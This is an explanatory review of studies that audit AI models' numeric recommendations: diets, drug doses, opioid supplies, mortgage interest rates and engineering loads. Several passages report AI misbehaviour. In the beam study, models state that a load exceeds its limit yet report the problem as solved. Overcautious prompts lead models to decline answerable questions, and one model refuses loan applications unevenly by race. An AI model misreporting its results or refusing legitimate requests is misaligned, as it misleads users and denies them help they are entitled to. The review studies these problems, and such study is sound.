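Some of the grades contradict each other. Alomair classed the worst error in every plan as major or critical, and defined a major error as one that could cause significant harm if uncorrected. But three of the 30 plans were rated acceptable without modification in the same evaluation. A second, independent grader might have shown which judgement to trust.

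Many doses were also missing, with ten of the 30 plans giving no potassium dose, 20 no sodium dose and 23 no calcium dose. The potassium result probably still holds, because the ten missing doses would have had to average 80 mEq below the pharmacist's to bring the overall average difference down to zero. For calcium, Gemini's median of −90% and ChatGPT's of +25% come from only seven values across all the chatbots, which is too few to show whether the chatbots' calcium doses tend to be high or low.

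The contrast with the diet plans shows that bias is specific to a task rather than general to a model. Alomair used GPT-5.3, whose energy figures for intravenous feeding were typically 50% above the pharmacist's. Dobrowolski used GPT-5.5, a closely related version of ChatGPT, whose menus were 14% below the target. The two studies also used different standards, so the task doesn't explain all of the difference. But an auditor can't use a chatbot's bias on one task to correct its numbers on another. Adding the 695 kcal missing from the teenagers' diets to the intravenous plans would raise the plans' average excess from 510 to about 1,200 kcal.

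### Antibiotic doses that change from run to run

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a chatbot's answers about antibiotics change when someone asks again, which the teenagers' diets and intravenous plans do not show. The changes were large and worrying. The three cases were a woman with sudden kidney failure and two children whose blood was passing through a filtering machine. Kidneys and filters both remove antibiotics from the blood, so the right dose depends on how well each is working. Too low a dose may fail to cure the infection, and too much cefepime, one of the drugs, can damage the nervous system.

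Six investigators separately reviewed the published evidence, agreed on reference doses, and then put the cases to six AI systems between July and September 2025. They scored an answer as concordant if the dose, timing and infusion time all matched the reference, and as partly concordant if only the total daily dose matched. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a reference work that many hospitals use. To measure repeatability, each investigator gave the same questions to one system three times.

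| System | Concordance with the investigators | Concordance with Lexicomp | Average variation across three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |

Some systems' results depended greatly on the choice of standard. Claude matched Copilot when judged against the investigators' doses but fell far behind it when judged against Lexicomp. OpenEvidence, which is designed for doctors, did best on both standards.

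Hambrick and colleagues calculated variation by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest daily dose by the lowest, so a range from 200 to 2,000 mg counts as 900%. One very low answer can therefore produce a very large figure. A system that repeated its dose exactly in two cases but gave 200 to 2,000 mg in the third would have an average of 300%. The ranking of the systems is uncertain because there were so few cases and only one investigator repeated the questions for each system. Claude's figure also leaves out the runs in which it declined to recommend a dose. But even the smallest average, 50%, means that one run might recommend 2 g a day and another 3 g.

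The study doesn't show whether any system is biased, because a discordant dose could be too high or too low, and the published examples include both. In one run, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10 kg child, when the investigators' range was 800 to 1,200 mg. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine, which Hambrick and colleagues considered potentially toxic. Their supplementary tables list the recommended doses, so another researcher could calculate the ratio of each to the reference and see whether each system's doses tend to be too high or too low.

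Answers that included calculations did not always recommend a good dose. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 of its 18 answers and OpenEvidence used them in none, yet OpenEvidence agreed with the investigators far more often. Claude correctly calculated how fast the filter and the body would clear meropenem, but still recommended a low daily dose. It then stated the hourly dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram, ten times what its daily total implied. A doctor who checked only the equations could have missed both the low daily dose and the misplaced decimal point.

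### Reproducible scores are not reproducible doses

A study of dose adjustments for older patients seems to contradict these findings, because it describes chatbots' answers as highly reproducible. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) used the records of 100 hospital patients, each taking at least five drugs. In October 2024, the researchers asked four chatbots whether each patient's doses should be adjusted for kidney function. They asked in German and English and repeated every question eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers from models that are now old.

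The researchers compared the quality of the answers on the two dates, not the doses. A pharmacist scored each answer out of 21 points, with up to eight for correct and accurate dosing and another eight for citing sources and choosing suitable ones. An answer that halved the correct dose and one that doubled it could therefore receive the same score, and the researchers would have counted them as reproducible.

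Average scores on the two dates differed by 6% or less, and none of the overall differences was statistically significant. But for patients taking 10 to 14 drugs, Gemini's score in English for correct dose recommendations, the most important part of the overall score, differed by a statistically significant 17% between the two dates.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite scored lower on patients with worse kidney function, who most needed a dose adjustment, and their answers for these patients had more potential for harm. The correlations with the score were fairly weak, from −0.22 to −0.36, and only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function. Even so, the trend suggests that an audit of typical patients could miss unsafe doses for the few whose kidneys are failing.

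The two kidney studies also used different kinds of question. Many of the older patients were taking common drugs for which databases already list the dose adjustments or record that none is needed. Evidence on antibiotic doses during blood filtering is much scarcer, so Hambrick and colleagues tested the systems where their answers were less likely to rest on published evidence. Their results therefore don't show how much answers usually vary from run to run across all drug doses.

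### Potassium and arithmetic

Audits of other drugs show how often models make mistakes, but they differ in how much they show about whether the doses are too high or too low. *Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat on 20 cases of low potassium, three times each. The model's recommendations were correct 45% of the time without a dosing guideline and 65% with one. Its stated confidence was high for every answer. The abstract doesn't report the direction of the errors, so the model could have recommended too much potassium, too little, or a mixture.

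A panel of clinicians wrote the guideline that the study used as its standard, and 54 outside clinicians reviewed the management it recommended. The outside clinicians agreed with it at least somewhat in only 67% of their evaluations, so some of the model's apparent errors may be choices that a reasonable doctor would defend.

The standard is much less open to dispute when the answer is a matter of arithmetic. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine pediatric dose calculations to three models in 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude made no mistakes, while 101 nurses averaged 93%. Llama 3 8B, a small model, got about a third of the questions wrong, and every wrong dose was too low. This may be only weak evidence of bias, because if the model made three independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, all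 three would be in the same direction one time in four.

### Opioids after surgery

Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Audits* that the options a model is given can increase the amount it prescribes. They asked four models how large a supply of an opioid painkiller to give patients after surgery. The test used ten case descriptions, each with eight combinations of race and gender. In every case, an expert had chosen a one-week supply over a four-week supply.

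Given the same two options, GPT-4.1-mini chose one week every time. Roy and colleagues then added "two weeks" and "none of the above" without changing the patients, and the model chose more than one week in 32.5% of cases. If it chose two weeks in all those cases, its bias rose from zero to a little over two days' supply. The rate varied from 30% to 40% between racial groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so patients in every group would have received more on average.

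GPT-4o-mini's results show why an auditor needs signed differences as well as a count of correct answers. The model agreed with the expert in 20% of cases when it had two options and in only 10% when it had four. But if its wrong answers moved from four weeks to two, the extra options brought it closer to the expert on average, reducing its mean excess from about 2.4 weeks to 0.9.

In a further test, Roy and colleagues added details such as a history of opioid use and changed the "medium" option from two weeks to three. GPT-4o-mini chose "medium" in 90% of cases before the change and 87% after it. Most of its patients would therefore have received an extra week of opioids just because "medium" now meant a larger supply. No expert had set doses for these more detailed cases, so the test shows how easily the recommendation changes but not whether it was wrong.

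Supplying medical guidelines helped some models more than others. With four options, GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, agreed with the expert in 59% of cases without the guidelines and in every case with them. GPT-4o-mini's agreement rose from 10% to 56%.

These results are limited evidence about the direction of any bias because the expert always chose the smallest supply. A model could go too low only by refusing to name a supply, so even one that was equally likely to prescribe too much or too little would appear too generous. To test for bias in both directions, an audit needs some patients for whom the right answer is a middle or high dose. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes could be run-to-run variation.

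### Over-the-counter painkillers

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, five times each. The questions, most of them from Reddit, included doses that the label permits and doses that it forbids, so the study could detect errors in both directions. Two people separately labelled every question using the rules on US packaging and agreed on 222. Some questions left out information needed for the decision, and the correct response was to point this out.

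The models erred in different directions on the same questions. Mistral-7B approved 61% of the forbidden doses, so its mistakes would often lead people to take too much. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 15%, but it failed to approve almost half of the permitted doses. Overall accuracy, 45% for Mistral-7B and 55% for GPT-5.6-terra, shows little of this difference.

Yes-or-no answers make the size of an error harder to judge, though one example gives an idea. A user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved because the total stayed within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, but each dose was double the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

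Repeating a question would not have exposed most of these mistakes. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, with 94% of its runs matching its most common answer, but that answer was right for only 55% of questions. For every model, consistency exceeded accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

Extra instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When Kousar and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, its approvals of forbidden doses fell from 23% to zero. Its overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 31%, because it usually answered that it couldn't decide. Most people with an answerable question would have gone without an answer, and an auditor who counted only dangerous approvals would miss this.

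### Which audits can separate bias from variation?

None of the main audits combined repeated runs, a standard from several experts, and measurements of the size and direction of errors. The studies that measured size and direction didn't analyse repeated runs, and those that repeated their questions mostly recorded whether an answer was right.

| Audit | Repeated runs? | Several experts behind the standard? | Signed errors? |
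|---|---|---|---|
| Bilen and colleagues, teenagers' diets | Two sessions, but the results cover one | No, one dietitian | Yes |
| Dobrowolski, menus for a stated target | No | Not needed, as the request gave the target | Yes |
| Alomair, intravenous feeding | No | No, one pharmacist | Yes |
| Hambrick and colleagues, antibiotics | Yes, three | Yes, a consensus of the investigators | No |
| *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* | Yes, two, but compared by score | No, a dosing database and product information | No |
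| *Don’t stop the heart*, potassium | Yes, three | Yes, a clinician panel | No |
| Roy and colleagues, opioids | No | No, one expert | Direction only, and almost always upwards by design |
| Kousar and colleagues, painkillers | Yes, five | Two people applied the label rules | Direction only |

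## What have audits of loan terms and engineering quantities found?

In most audits of mortgage advice, AI models recommended worse terms for Black applicants, or applicants in mostly non-white neighbourhoods, than for white applicants with identical finances. Much less evidence exists on whether the recommended interest rates are too high or too low overall. Evidence on engineering quantities is even more limited. In one study, AI-designed parts were usually stronger than they needed to be, and in another, some models accepted loads that would make a beam collapse.

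### The same application twice

To test for unequal treatment, auditors submit the same loan application twice and change one detail, such as the applicant's race. Income, debts and credit score stay the same, so a consistent difference between the two interest rates must come from the changed detail. The auditor doesn't need to know the right rate, because the test only compares the two rates with each other.

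For the same reason, this design can't detect bias against a standard. Suppose the right rate for an application is 6.5%, and two hypothetical models give the rates below.

| | Black applicant | White applicant | Bias against 6.5% | Gap between applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.6% | 6.4% | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Model B | 6.9% | 6.9% | +0.4 points | 0 |

Model A's average rate matches the standard, but on a 30-year loan of $300,000 its Black customers would pay about $39 a month more than its white customers, or roughly $14,000 in total. Model B's rates show no racial gap but are too high for everyone. Catching both errors would take a matched audit for Model A and a comparison of average rates with the standard for Model B, since each test would miss the other model's error.

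To measure bias, an auditor needs one of the existing standards for loan pricing. A lender's pricing grid lists a rate or surcharge for each combination of credit score and loan size relative to the property's value. The grid is precise but reflects only one lender's policy. The rates that lenders actually charged cover more of the market, but they also reflect competition, timing and any past discrimination. Later defaults show how risky borrowers turned out to be, but only for approved loans.

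### A large matched audit of mortgages

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public records don't include credit scores, so they gave each application three invented ones (640, 715 and 790). They tested each score with the applicant labelled as Black and as white, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 requests in total. In each request, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer, in half-point steps from 3% to 10%.

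GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. It also offered Black applicants higher interest rates, averaging 4.73% compared with 4.38% for white applicants, a gap of 0.35 percentage points. The model could change rates only in steps of half a percentage point, so if every difference was a single step up, about 70% of Black applicants were quoted a higher rate than their white counterparts.

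The gaps were wider for riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, they grew to 13.3 percentage points for approvals and 47 basis points for rates. Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

Six versions of the same application aren't independent cases, but the results held when the researchers grouped the answers by application. They also held at a higher temperature.

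The researchers also submitted applications that didn't mention race, to see whether the gap came from the model raising one group's rate or lowering the other's. Compared with those applications, the label "Black" added 30 basis points and "Hispanic" added 12, while "white" subtracted 5 and "Asian" subtracted 6. Most of the gap between Black and white applicants therefore came from higher rates for Black applicants.

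Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models that were current in April 2024. Each gap in the table is the result for Black applicants minus the result for white applicants.

| Model | Approval gap | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | −31.9 points | +47 basis points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | −8.3 points | +37 basis points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 points | +35 basis points |
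| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 points | +24 basis points |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 points | +24 basis points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 points | +19 basis points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | +0.3 points | +9 basis points |
| Llama 3 8B | None, approved everyone | +7 basis points |

All eight models recommended charging Black applicants more, including three with no significant approval gap. An audit of approvals alone would have missed the disparity in those three. Claude 3 Opus also refused unevenly, giving no usable answer to 26% of the applications labelled Black, even after up to ten tries, while answering almost all of those labelled white.

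Lenders wouldn't normally tell a model an applicant's race, but a model can infer it from other details. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, GPT-4 Turbo's rate gap was 10 basis points. When they gave only the applicant's city, rates were 6 basis points higher for the city with the largest share of Black residents in each state than for the city with the smallest. Names and cities also carry other information, so race may not fully explain these smaller gaps.

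### Were the rates right?

GPT-4 Turbo's rates in the main experiment averaged 4.55%, while lenders had charged an average of 4.98% on the original applications. The difference of −43 basis points is not a usable estimate of bias, because the credit scores were invented and the prompt gave only the year. Mortgage rates rose from 3.22% to 6.42% during 2022, so a rate that was right in January would have been far too low by October.

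For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores and left race out of the prompt. They compared the model's rate with the lender's *spread*, the amount by which a loan's annual cost exceeds the going rate for a comparable loan to a low-risk borrower. Where the lender's spread was one percentage point higher, the model's rate was 0.55 points higher on average. The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.4, though Bowen and colleagues call the relationship strong. It is certainly not due to chance, but even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the model's rates were right.

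The model's rates predicted missed payments better than the lenders' spreads did. Borrowers whose model rate was one standard deviation higher were 5.9 percentage points more likely to fall at least 30 days behind, compared with 2.7 points for the lenders' spread. But neither measure significantly improved the prediction once the analysis included the borrower's credit score, so the model's rates mostly reflected information already in the score.

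Bowen and colleagues also argue that the racial gap can't reflect real risk, because Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +9 points, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The gap between matched applications doesn't depend on this argument, since both versions of an application had the same finances.

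### Can an instruction close the gap?

Bowen and colleagues then added one sentence before each question, telling the model to use no bias. The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A sentence about complying with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

The instruction also lowered rates overall. White applicants' average rate fell by 11 basis points and Black applicants' by 32, or about 21 across both groups. A lender that used the instruction to treat people more equally would also have cut its average rate by about a fifth of a percentage point. An auditor who tests such a fix should measure the bias again as well as the gap between groups.

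In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave five open models from 2024 the same 197 simulated loan applications twice, once for a Black applicant and once for a white one. When the applications included full financial details, all five models charged Black applicants more, by 5 to 32 basis points. Four of them exceeded the gap of about 6.5 basis points that earlier research had found among human lenders after controlling for similar details. They also warn that an instruction to a model may hide a bias without removing it.

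Those averages combine many pairs with no gap and a few with a large one. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest average gap, 32 basis points, but its rates differed in only 34 of the 197 pairs. If the average covers all the pairs, the Black applicants in those 34 received rates about 1.9 percentage points higher on average.

The direction of the bias also depended on what else the prompt contained. When the prompt gave only race and credit score, the model Command R recommended interest rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white ones. When the prompt gave the full details, the rates were 23 basis points higher for Black applicants. An auditor who used only the short prompt would have reported a large bias in favor of Black applicants.

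Cook and Kazinnik base their warning on the models' internal calculations, where they could trace the applicant's race through many layers. They adjusted those calculations directly rather than trying the instruction that Bowen and colleagues used, and this reduced the average size of the gaps by about a third. The adjustment would probably work less well on new applications, because they chose its strength using the same applications they reported results on. In one demonstration, they closed the gap by moving the white applicants' rates to match the Black applicants' rates, which makes the treatment equal whether or not the Black applicants' rates were right.

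The most recent audit, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), found instructions unreliable in practice. It covered 8,373 real applications from five US states. The prompts never mentioned the applicant's race. Only the description of the neighbourhood changed, from one with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents to a mostly white one with a similar income in the same metropolitan area.

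Three of the four small open models denied applications significantly more often with a non-white neighbourhood than with a white one in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the applications but 34.0% of the same ones with a white neighbourhood. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in denials, but it gave more reasons for denying applicants from non-white neighbourhoods and often chose the uninformative reason "other".

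Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling them to act as fair-lending examiners raised Llama's gap to 14.1, and telling them to follow fair-lending law raised Qwen's to 6.8. These results are compatible with the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo, but they mean a lender has to test an instruction on the model it plans to use.

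Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores to put in the prompts, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. They also didn't ask the models for interest rates. Real lenders had denied all the applications, so by the lenders' standard Llama was too lenient with both versions in New York, and more lenient when the neighbourhood was white.

### Equal answers, unequal internals

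A model can also pass a matched audit while representing the two groups differently internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B, with only the applicant's name differing within each pair. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Decisions differed in only 22 pairs, so the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence of equal treatment because the interval excludes a large gap.

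However, the model's internal calculations differed for the two sets of names. When the researchers artificially strengthened that difference, the model rejected nearly all the white-named applicants it had previously approved. A similar change in the opposite direction had little effect. An automated search also found instructions that never mentioned race but led the model to approve about 38% of white-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones.

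The applicants in the original test were still treated equally, and ordinary users don't strengthen a model's internal signals. The practical risk is that a lender rewrites its prompt or retrains the model after the audit. Tripathy and Buckmann showed that either change can bring back a gap, so an audit that finds no gap applies only to the exact prompt and model version tested. Their test covered approvals but not interest rates. In the earlier audit, GPT-4 approved applicants equally but still recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

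### "Conservative" has no fixed sign

Engineers call an estimate conservative if its error makes the design safer. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate depends on how the part could fail. Wilke (2026) addresses this problem under the name "task-dependent conservatism" in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*.

Suppose an AI gives the stiffness of steel as 180 gigapascals when the right value is 200, a signed difference of −10%. An engineer who uses that figure to calculate how far a shelf bracket will bend gets an answer 11% too large and may thicken the bracket, which is safe. But if a steel bar sits between two rigid walls and heats up by 50°C, the stress in it is proportional to its stiffness, so the engineer would calculate 108 megapascals instead of 120 and might approve a bar that is too weak.

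The same happens with loads. Overestimating the weight of a roof is safe when sizing the columns that hold it up but dangerous when checking whether the wind could lift it off.

An average over both kinds of problem can be misleading. If an AI's stiffness is 10% too low for every bracket and 10% too high for every heated bar, its average bias is zero, although every error is on the safe side. Reversing the signs would put every error on the dangerous side without changing the average. An auditor therefore needs to record, for each way the part could fail, whether the AI's number makes the part look stronger or weaker than it is.

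Wilke's own test involved a single steel bracket. AI agents estimated its dimensions from a photograph, calculated the stresses, concluded that it would fail and proposed a redesign. Wilke then measured the real bracket and published the differences. One bracket can't show whether such estimates are usually too large or too small, but the same method would work for auditing many brackets.

### Parts that are stronger than necessary

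*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to design load-bearing aluminium parts with a safety factor between 2 and 5, using as little material as possible. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, divided by the highest stress in the part, so with a factor of 2 the load could double before the part started to deform permanently. After each attempt, software simulated the part under load and the model could revise its design.

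The researchers also ran a smaller test in which the models didn't get the simulation results. The table shows the average safety factor from the main experiment, followed by the share of designs in the smaller test with a safety factor above 5 (overbuilt) or below 2 (underbuilt).

| Model | Average safety factor, with simulation | Overbuilt, without simulation | Underbuilt, without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
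| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.97 | 57% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.96 | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.18 | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.04 | 80% | 0% |

All four average safety factors are above 3.5, the middle of the range, and those of the two Claude models are almost at the top. The models were also supposed to save material, so the best designs would have had factors close to 2. A simple bar under tension needs two and a half times as much metal for a safety factor of 5 as for a factor of 2.

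All four averages must include designs outside the range of 2 to 5, so Berger and colleagues' description of them as averages of approved designs can't be quite right. If every Claude Opus design had been within that range, with an average of 4.97, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.3, but the reported figure is 1.6. The other three standard deviations are also too large.

The procedure may explain part of the result. Early designs were usually too strong, and the models trimmed them over several rounds. If the process stops as soon as the safety factor drops into the range, the final value will tend to be just under the upper limit of 5. A model told to keep trimming might have reached a lower safety factor.

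That explanation doesn't apply to the test without simulation results. Going by its percentages, 17 of the 27 designs were overbuilt (too heavy), four were underbuilt (too weak) and six were within the range. Even with simulation results, a quarter of Claude Sonnet's designs in this comparison were underbuilt, although its average in the main experiment was near the top of the range. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that its designs waste metal but are safe.

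### Loads beyond the limit

A model can also calculate a limit almost perfectly and then fail to reject a problem that exceeds it. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Two independent computer programs had calculated the load at which each beam would collapse and the speed at which each disk would burst. Some problems stayed below the limit, and others exceeded it by 0.01% to 30%. The right response to an impossible problem was to decline to solve it.

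Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and none of the 70 possible ones. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams in the main test. They accepted some loads that were 10% to 30% above the load at which the beam would collapse.

When asked separately for the limits, these three models were typically off by no more than 0.014%, about 700 times less than a 10% overload, so poor arithmetic wasn't the reason. In 27 of their 74 accepted answers, all from the two Claude models, the reply stated that the load or speed was over the limit, or gave a limit lower than that load or speed, but still reported the problem as solved. An audit that measured only the signed difference between each model's limit and the true one would have found almost no bias and passed all three.

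The way the researchers asked the questions caused part of the problem. Each beam question requested four quantities, only one of which became meaningless after collapse, but the model had to label the whole answer "solved" or "cannot solve". When Claude Opus 5 could label each quantity separately, it rejected 14 of the 20 impossible beams instead of three, though this gain didn't carry over consistently to new designs. The original wording also didn't state an assumption about the beam's middle support, and under a different assumption most of the impossible loads became possible. But when Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Claude Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20.

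The models did better when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. In a new set of problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received. Neither rejected a possible one. Engineers who use AI recommendations could ask this question as a separate check before they accept a full answer.

As with the painkiller questions, making a model more cautious can make its answers worse. A prompt that deducted nine points for a wrong answer and none for declining helped Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from five, and made no mistakes on the possible ones. But with the same prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 sound beams.

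### One grade too tight

Manufacturing tolerances are a good subject for an audit because an international standard, ISO 286, sets their sizes in numbered grades. No machine makes every shaft exactly 25 mm thick, so engineers specify on the drawing how much the diameter may vary. For a 25 mm shaft, grade 6 allows a total variation of 13 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and grade 7 allows 21.

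Suppose a design needs grade 7 and an AI recommends grade 6. The signed difference in tolerance is −8 micrometres. The shaft will still work, but the tighter tolerance makes it more expensive to produce. If a workshop's shaft diameters follow a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 4 micrometres, about nine shafts in 1,000 fall outside grade 7, compared with about 104 for grade 6. The workshop must rework those shafts, scrap them or buy a more precise machine.

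An auditor should measure this bias in grades or ratios, because the difference in micrometres depends on the size of the part. For a 100 mm shaft, grade 6 allows 22 micrometres and grade 7 allows 35, so recommending grade 6 instead of grade 7 gives a difference of −13 micrometres, compared with −8 for the smaller shaft. The ratio is almost the same for both shafts, at 0.63 and 0.62.

ISO 286 gives the width of each grade but doesn't specify which grade a part needs. To check the AI's choice of grade, an auditor could ask several engineers to choose grades for 40 parts with varied requirements, then ask the AI about each part several times. If the AI's usual answer was one grade too tight for 30 parts and right for the other ten, its bias would be −0.75 grades, and its tolerances would be about 30% narrower than necessary on average. Choosing too loose a grade is more dangerous than choosing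 one too tight, because the shaft may jam or rattle in its bearing.

None of the engineering studies described here tested recommended tolerances, so they provide no evidence on whether AI models choose grades that are too tight or too loose.

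## What pushes a model's numbers in one direction?

An audit can show that a model's calorie targets are too low without showing why. To find a cause, researchers send a model two prompts that differ in one detail, or compare a model before and after one stage of its training. The results show that the wording of a question, unrelated numbers in it and the last stages of training can all shift a model's answers. Few of these experiments involved doses, diets or loans, so auditors can use them to decide what to test, but not to explain the errors that audits have already found.

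### Asking about success or failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked 16 models how likely the student was to pass and, in a separate request, how likely she was not to pass. The two answers should add up to 100%. Each model's score is the average of:

chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

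Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 to +16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores.

But the formula doesn't distinguish optimism from pessimism, because it is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure scores +10, and so does one that answers 40% for success and 70% for failure. The averages below, from a smaller trial of six of the models, show how much this matters. The last column averages each model's two estimates of success, its direct answer and 100 minus its answer for failure.

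| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Score | Success, from both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | +13 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | +10 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | +6 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | +5 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | +4 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | −8 | 47% |

Haiku is classed as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, but combining each model's two answers gives the same 47% chance of success. The scenarios are invented, so nobody knows the true chances, and these figures don't show whether a model is too hopeful.

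The experiment shows that most models overstate whichever outcome the question is about. GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at 57% when asked about success, but its answers about failure implied a 44% chance of success. The same could happen with amounts of money. For example, a chatbot could tell the buyer of a $300,000 house to borrow $250,000 and, in another conversation, to pay a deposit of $70,000, which add up to $20,000 more than the price. An auditor who asked only about the loan wouldn't notice the discrepancy.

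The effect also depends on the task. In a trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to about 63 out of 100, whereas its two probabilities had added up to 110. So a correction developed for one kind of question could make answers to another kind worse.

### Putting the standard in the prompt

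On 15 other items, which stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, the average score was zero. For example, one item gave a graduate programme's admission rate as 25%, and the models repeated that figure. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to put a professional standard in the prompt, but Cho and Koshiyama didn't add the missing probabilities to the original 60 scenarios, and some of the 15 items were calculations about dice and cards. The result shows that models can copy or calculate a simple number, which is easier than applying a dosing rule to a patient.

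Kousar and colleagues tested that harder task by adding the label's dosing facts to their questions about painkillers. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. Approvals of forbidden doses rose for three models and fell for three, and six models became worse at identifying questions that lacked essential information. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 55% to 67%, but the share of incomplete questions it identified fell from 79% to 67%. When the prompt contained both the facts and a checklist, seven of the eight models became more accurate and seven approved fewer forbidden doses.

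Comparing a model's answers with and without the standard in the prompt can help find the cause of a bias. If a calorie bias disappears when the prompt includes the dietitian's formula, the model was probably using a different formula or activity level. If the bias remains, the model is probably misapplying the formula. Only the answers without the formula show what ordinary users get.

### Training that bunches numbers together

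A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then give it *alignment training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models before and after this training. Each model scored translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, ten times per item, and the researchers averaged the scores.

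The scores varied widely before alignment training but clustered around 8 afterwards, even though human ratings were distributed quite differently from one language to another. In the most extreme case, Gemma's scores for English-to-German translations became so concentrated that their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Still, in 24 of 28 comparisons on translations, the trained model agreed with people better than the untrained one, which often followed the instructions poorly.

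A preference for certain numbers can push a model's recommendations too high in some cases and too low in others. For example, if a chatbot starts from a usual target of 2,000 kcal and moves only halfway towards what each person needs, it will recommend too much for people who need less than 2,000 kcal and too little for people who need more.

| Person's requirement | Chatbot's target | Signed difference |
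|---|---|---|
| 1,600 kcal | 1,800 kcal | +200 kcal |
| 2,000 kcal | 2,000 kcal | 0 |
| 2,800 kcal | 2,400 kcal | −400 kcal |

If the usual number is m and the model moves a share k of the way from m towards the requirement, the signed difference is (1 − k) × (m − requirement). Targets are therefore too high when the requirement is below m and too low when it is above m. A single average can hide this pattern, as it can with other biases that vary with the quantity.

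A model's answers may reasonably shift somewhat towards the middle when the prompt leaves out the person's weight or activity, so an auditor should test for this shift with complete descriptions. Counting how often the most common answer appears also helps. If 1,800 kcal makes up 40% of the answers but only 5% of the reference values, the model gives that number too often. Rounding to the nearest 100 kcal is a separate effect that changes a target by at most 50 kcal.

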